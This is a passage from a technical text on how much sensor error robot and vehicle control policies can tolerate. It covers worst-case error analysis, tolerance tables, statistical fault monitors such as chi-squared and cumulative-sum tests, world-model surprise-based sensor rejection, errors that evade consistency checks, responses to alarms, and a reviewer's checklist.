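Fixed and varying error can have different worst cases here, as they can in the game with nature. Kraske and colleagues show the difference with a rover that can drive through a sandy corridor or take a longer way round. The sand is passable if it is large-grained and smooth, or small-grained and angular. The rover measures the size first and then the texture, and each measurement is right 99% of the time.

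Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover would get stuck in it. If the rover measures the size correctly, it drives into the sand when it misreads the texture as smooth. If it has already misread the size as small, it drives in when it correctly reads the texture as angular. A texture sensor with a fixed error rate can't be as harmful as possible in both cases, because raising the rate makes the rover more likely to get stuck in the first case and less likely in the second. If the error rate can vary, the worst case may be a texture sensor that is less accurate after a correct size reading and nearly perfect after a wrong one.

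When probabilities could move by up to 0.1, the rover's worst value was 0.852 under fixed error and 0.847 under varying error. The largest deviation that kept the fall in value to 10% was 0.108 under fixed error and 0.101 under varying error. Varying error is again the more cautious assumption, and its figure is much quicker to calculate. The researchers prove that nature's choices need to depend only on the controller's current memory node, not on the whole history of readings.

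In a fuller version of the task, the designer allows a 20% fall in value, and the tolerable deviation is 0.2. A measurement that is normally right 99% of the time could be right only 79% of the time without the value falling by more than that. In simulations, the loss came from bad readings that sent the rover into the sand when the corridor was impassable. When it was passable, bad readings sent the rover the long way round more often, but it still arrived.

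### How much error three tasks can bear

The tolerance varies greatly between tasks. The table gives the deviation at which the worst-case loss of value reaches each level under varying error. In the second task, a caregiver uses a baby's crying to decide when to feed it. In the third, a rover on a 5 × 5 grid checks which of three rocks are worth collecting.

| Task | 5% loss | 25% loss | 85% loss |
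|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind a door | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| Crying baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |
| Rock sampling | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | not possible |

In the tiger problem, hearing the tiger correctly 80.3% of the time instead of 85% can reduce the policy's value by 85%. In rock sampling, no observation error in the set reduces the value by more than 35%, probably because the rover also gets a reward for driving off the map, whatever it has learned about the rocks. The researchers tried at least 100,000 randomly chosen extreme sensor models for each setting and found none worse than the calculated limit. In these tasks, sensor models with a fixed error reduced the value as much as those with a varying error.

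A designer can use such tolerances to calculate how many trials a test needs. Measuring an accuracy near 85% to within 0.0031, with 95% confidence, takes about 51,000 independent trials, while a margin of 0.0469 takes only about 220. If 51,000 trials aren't feasible, it is better to know this before the policy is deployed, and a less sensitive policy may cost less than the tests.

Kraske and colleagues compare two such policies for inspecting manufactured parts, half of which are defective. One is written for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for one that is about 90% accurate. With the machine it was designed for, each policy lets through roughly one defective part in 100. Under the second policy, the machine can be much less accurate before the same share of defective parts gets through.

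To see how this can happen, suppose one policy accepts a part after a single pass from the 99% machine, and another requires two independent passes from a 90% machine. Both accept 1% of defective parts. If each machine loses five percentage points of accuracy, the first policy accepts 6% of defective parts and the second only 2.25%. But even before the loss of accuracy, the second policy rejects 19% of good parts, compared with 1% for the first. The study counts only the defective parts that get through, so the tolerance it measures does not reflect the good parts rejected.

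The size of problem these methods can handle depends on the kind of error. Under varying error, the largest test was rock sampling on an 8 × 8 grid with 16,385 states, which took about 31 minutes. Under fixed error, a 7 × 7 grid with 6,273 states took three and a half hours, compared with six minutes under varying error. The number of unknown error rates matters more than the number of states. A version of the tiger problem with only 14 states but ten relevant unknowns ran out of memory under fixed error, while the varying-error calculation took about a hundredth of a second. The method also returns a single number for the whole sensor model, so a designer would have to vary the error rates one at a time to find out which one harms performance.

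### Signs of a wrong range during use

A policy can pass all these tests and still be used with a sensor that has left its range. The first evidence to check is the innovations, the differences between the sensor's readings and the system's predictions. Suppose the robot's filter makes a prediction with a variance of 1 and uses 0.25 for the rangefinder's noise variance *R*. The innovations should then have a variance of 1.25. If the true value of *R* is 4, their variance is 5, so the squared prediction errors are on average four times as large as the filter's model implies.

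**Chi-squared test.** The monitor divides each squared innovation by its expected variance, which gives a number *q* that averages 1 when the assumptions are right. If the innovations are also independent and Gaussian, the sum of *n* such numbers follows the chi-squared distribution with *n* degrees of freedom. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a high percentile of that distribution. The table uses the 99th percentile, which a correct filter would exceed in 1% of tests.

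| Readings per test | Threshold for the sum | Chance of an alarm if *R* = 1 | Chance of an alarm if *R* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 4% | 20% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 15% | 83% |
| 20 | 37.6 | 27% | 98% |
| 50 | 76.2 | 57% | over 99.9% |

A rangefinder that takes ten readings a second would complete a ten-reading test every second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per test would produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Reducing this to one every ten hours requires raising the threshold from 23.2 to about 39, and a single test then detects *R* = 4 less than half the time.

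**Cumulative-sum test.** This method doesn't divide the readings into blocks. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a particular fault and never lets the total fall below zero. For a change from *R* = 0.25 to *R* = 4, the rule is

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + 0.375\,q_t - 0.693\big)$$

The added amount is the logarithm of how many times more probable the innovation is under the fault than under normal operation. If the monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches 12.8, the average time between false alarms is at least 360,000 readings, or ten hours. If *R* changes to 4, the alarm comes after about 16 readings. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection of this change by only about three readings.

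The test works less well for faults it wasn't designed for. If *R* rises only to 1, the average change in the total is slightly negative, so the alarm may take a very long time to go off. But one reading six standard deviations from the prediction is enough to trigger it. Many rangefinders produce such a reading now and then, so the designer may want to cap the effect of any single *q*.

An alarm from either test shows that *R* = 0.25 is wrong, but not that the designer's range for *R* is wrong, because that range goes up to 4. To test the range, the monitor must use the largest innovation variance the range allows, which is 5. Even then, an alarm doesn't prove that the sensor is at fault, since a cyclist who starts to swerve also makes the innovations larger.

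**Cross-checks between sensors** avoid that ambiguity because subtracting one rangefinder's reading from another's cancels out the cyclist's movement. If both have independent errors with *R* = 0.25, a difference of more than 2.1 m is beyond three standard deviations. Widening the range for safety makes the cross-check less sensitive. If *R* may be as high as 4, the limit rises to 8.5 m, and an offset of 5 m could go unnoticed for some time. Averaging 25 differences lowers that limit to 1.7 m, provided that the noise is independent from one reading to the next.

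Too little disagreement between sensors can also be a warning. Two independent obstacle detectors with miss rates between 0.05 and 0.30 and false-alarm rates of 0.10 should disagree at 16–23% of crossings. If fog makes both report "clear" everywhere, they stop disagreeing. For sensors with hard error limits, the equivalent warning is a set of readings that no single true value could explain within those limits.

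The robot can also test its detector directly each time it passes an obstacle it knows about, such as its charging dock. The chance of missing the dock 11 or more times in 20 passes is less than 2% if the miss rate is 0.30, the top of the range, and about 76% if the miss rate is 0.60.

### Rejecting surprising sensors

These tests need a simple model of what the sensor should report. For camera images, they can instead use a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict how a scene will develop and what the agent will observe next. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use one to decide which sensors a simulated car should ignore. They measure surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's estimate of the situation after receiving the readings and its prediction beforehand.

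At each step, the system ranks the sensors by the surprise each produces on its own. It then removes them one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. With seven sensors, this takes about 14 evaluations instead of the 127 needed to test every combination, and the results were usually similar. During training, the researchers hide sensors at random so that a missing sensor doesn't itself raise the surprise.

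In a simulated driving test, noise, glare, jitter or delay disturbed up to five of the car's sensors. The car kept more of its reward than one with an ordinary world model or one trained only to cope with missing sensors. However, at least one sensor always worked, and several of the "sensors" were overhead maps drawn by the simulator, which no real car has.

A system with a single camera has no other camera to switch to. It instead rejects any image that the model reconstructs with an error more than five standard deviations above the normal average, and relies on its own predictions until an acceptable image arrives. These predictions gradually become less accurate, so this works only for short gaps.

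The researchers also tried two other ways to decide which images to reject: the surprise measure and a classifier they had trained to recognise random (Gaussian) noise. The table gives average driving scores with 75% of the images corrupted. Scores varied widely between runs.

| Corruption | Trained classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked areas | 484 | 276 |
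| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Jitter | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier was better at detecting the fault it was trained on and blocked areas, but much worse at detecting the other three faults. A designer who knows how a camera usually fails could reasonably run both.

The study measures driving performance but doesn't report detection delays or false-alarm rates. Its threshold of five standard deviations doesn't determine a false-alarm rate, because that rate depends on how the reconstruction errors are distributed. If they followed a normal distribution, about one clean image in 3.5 million would exceed the threshold, but for an arbitrary distribution the only guarantee is that no more than one in 26 will. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), defines both missing measures. It measures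 detection delay as the number of steps between when a change becomes observable and when the system detects it, and it counts false alarms in the unchanged training environment.

A more basic concern is that accurate readings can be surprising. If a child runs into the road and only one camera has a view of it, that camera's readings will differ from the model's prediction and the others' won't. A system that selects the least surprising combination of sensors may therefore drop the camera that can see the child. In a safety-critical system, it would be wiser to respond to a surprising reading with caution than to ignore it.

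### Errors that no consistency test can see

Every test in this section compares a reading with a prediction, another sensor's reading or a known object. The tests can't detect a wrong reading that is consistent with all three.

Slow drift is the simplest example. Suppose the rangefinder's offset grows by 5 cm with each reading and the filter has a gain of 0.8. The filter follows the drift, so its innovations shift by only about 6 cm on average, compared with an expected standard deviation of 1.1 m. After 100 readings the estimate is wrong by 5 m, but the average *q* has risen only from 1 to 1.003. Someone spoofing a GPS signal can create this kind of drift deliberately. A frozen camera pointed at an empty street may also pass, because its image exactly matches the model's prediction.

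Comparing sensors does not reveal an error they all share. This happened for a few seconds on Air France 447, while ice was affecting all three airspeed probes together. Smaller shared errors can persist indefinitely. If one obstacle in ten is a glass door that both of the robot's detectors miss, and each detector independently misses 15% of the other obstacles, both miss the same obstacle 12% of the time. But they disagree at 19% of crossings, which is in the middle of the expected range.

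To catch such errors, the robot needs a reference that the fault doesn't affect, such as a surveyed landmark for a drifting rangefinder or a different kind of sensor for glass. Engineers can also run regular tests with obstacles that are hard to detect, because checking the detector against a painted steel dock won't show that it can't detect glass.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm usually shows that something is wrong but not what it is. The possible responses differ in how much loss they cause after a false alarm and how much protection they give after a real one.

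| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the range | The sensor still works, but less well | The new limit may be another guess |
| Gather more data | Waiting is safe and the new readings are independent | Repeating the same error |
| Drop the sensor | The fault is clear and the other sensors are sufficient | Losing the only correct reading |
| Slow down | The sensor still detects hazards at short range | No help if it never detects them |
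| Stop | Standing still is safe | Blocking a road or hospital corridor |
| Hand over | A person is ready and can see the situation | Too little time, or too many calls |

Widening the range can change the robot's action. If the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 0.30 to 0.60, the expected loss of crossing after "clear" could be as high as 14.3, and under the minimax regret rule the robot waits where it previously crossed. It now needs four independent "clear" readings in a row, instead of two, before crossing is better than waiting at every miss rate in the range.

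Dropping a sensor is harder to undo safely than it looks because the system can no longer use it to check the others. Slowing from 2 m/s to 1 m/s doubles the number of readings per metre and cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Slowing down is often a sensible first response because a false alarm causes only a short delay. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car pull over when it can't trust its sensors, but they don't test this. A car also needs some working sensors to pull over, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

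If an operator needs eight seconds to understand the scene, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 16 m in the meantime, so it should slow down or stop before handing over control. Frequent false alarms may also lead operators to stop looking carefully at each call. With one false alarm per robot every ten hours, a company that runs 500 robots will get 50 needless calls an hour.

The designer should also decide in advance when normal operation may resume. If the robot returns to full speed after one good reading, patchy fog could make it switch back and forth every few seconds. Requiring a longer run of good readings, or a successful check against a known obstacle, makes this less likely.

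### A reviewer's checklist

1. What is the highest acceptable loss, who chose it, and how much sensor error can the policy bear before it exceeds that loss?
2. Is the whole range inside this tolerance, including the allowance for untested conditions?
3. Does the analysis assume fixed or varying error, and does it let all the error rates worsen together?
4. Which readings does it treat as impossible?
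5. What does each monitor compare the sensor with, and could the same fault affect both?
6. How many false alarms per hour does the monitor raise, how long does it take to detect the smallest harmful change, and how far does the robot travel in that time?
7. Which harmful errors would pass every test, and how often does someone check for them by other means?
8. Is the fallback safe everywhere the robot goes, and does it rely on the sensor under suspicion?
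9. Has anyone introduced faults on purpose and followed them all the way from the first bad reading to the robot's response?
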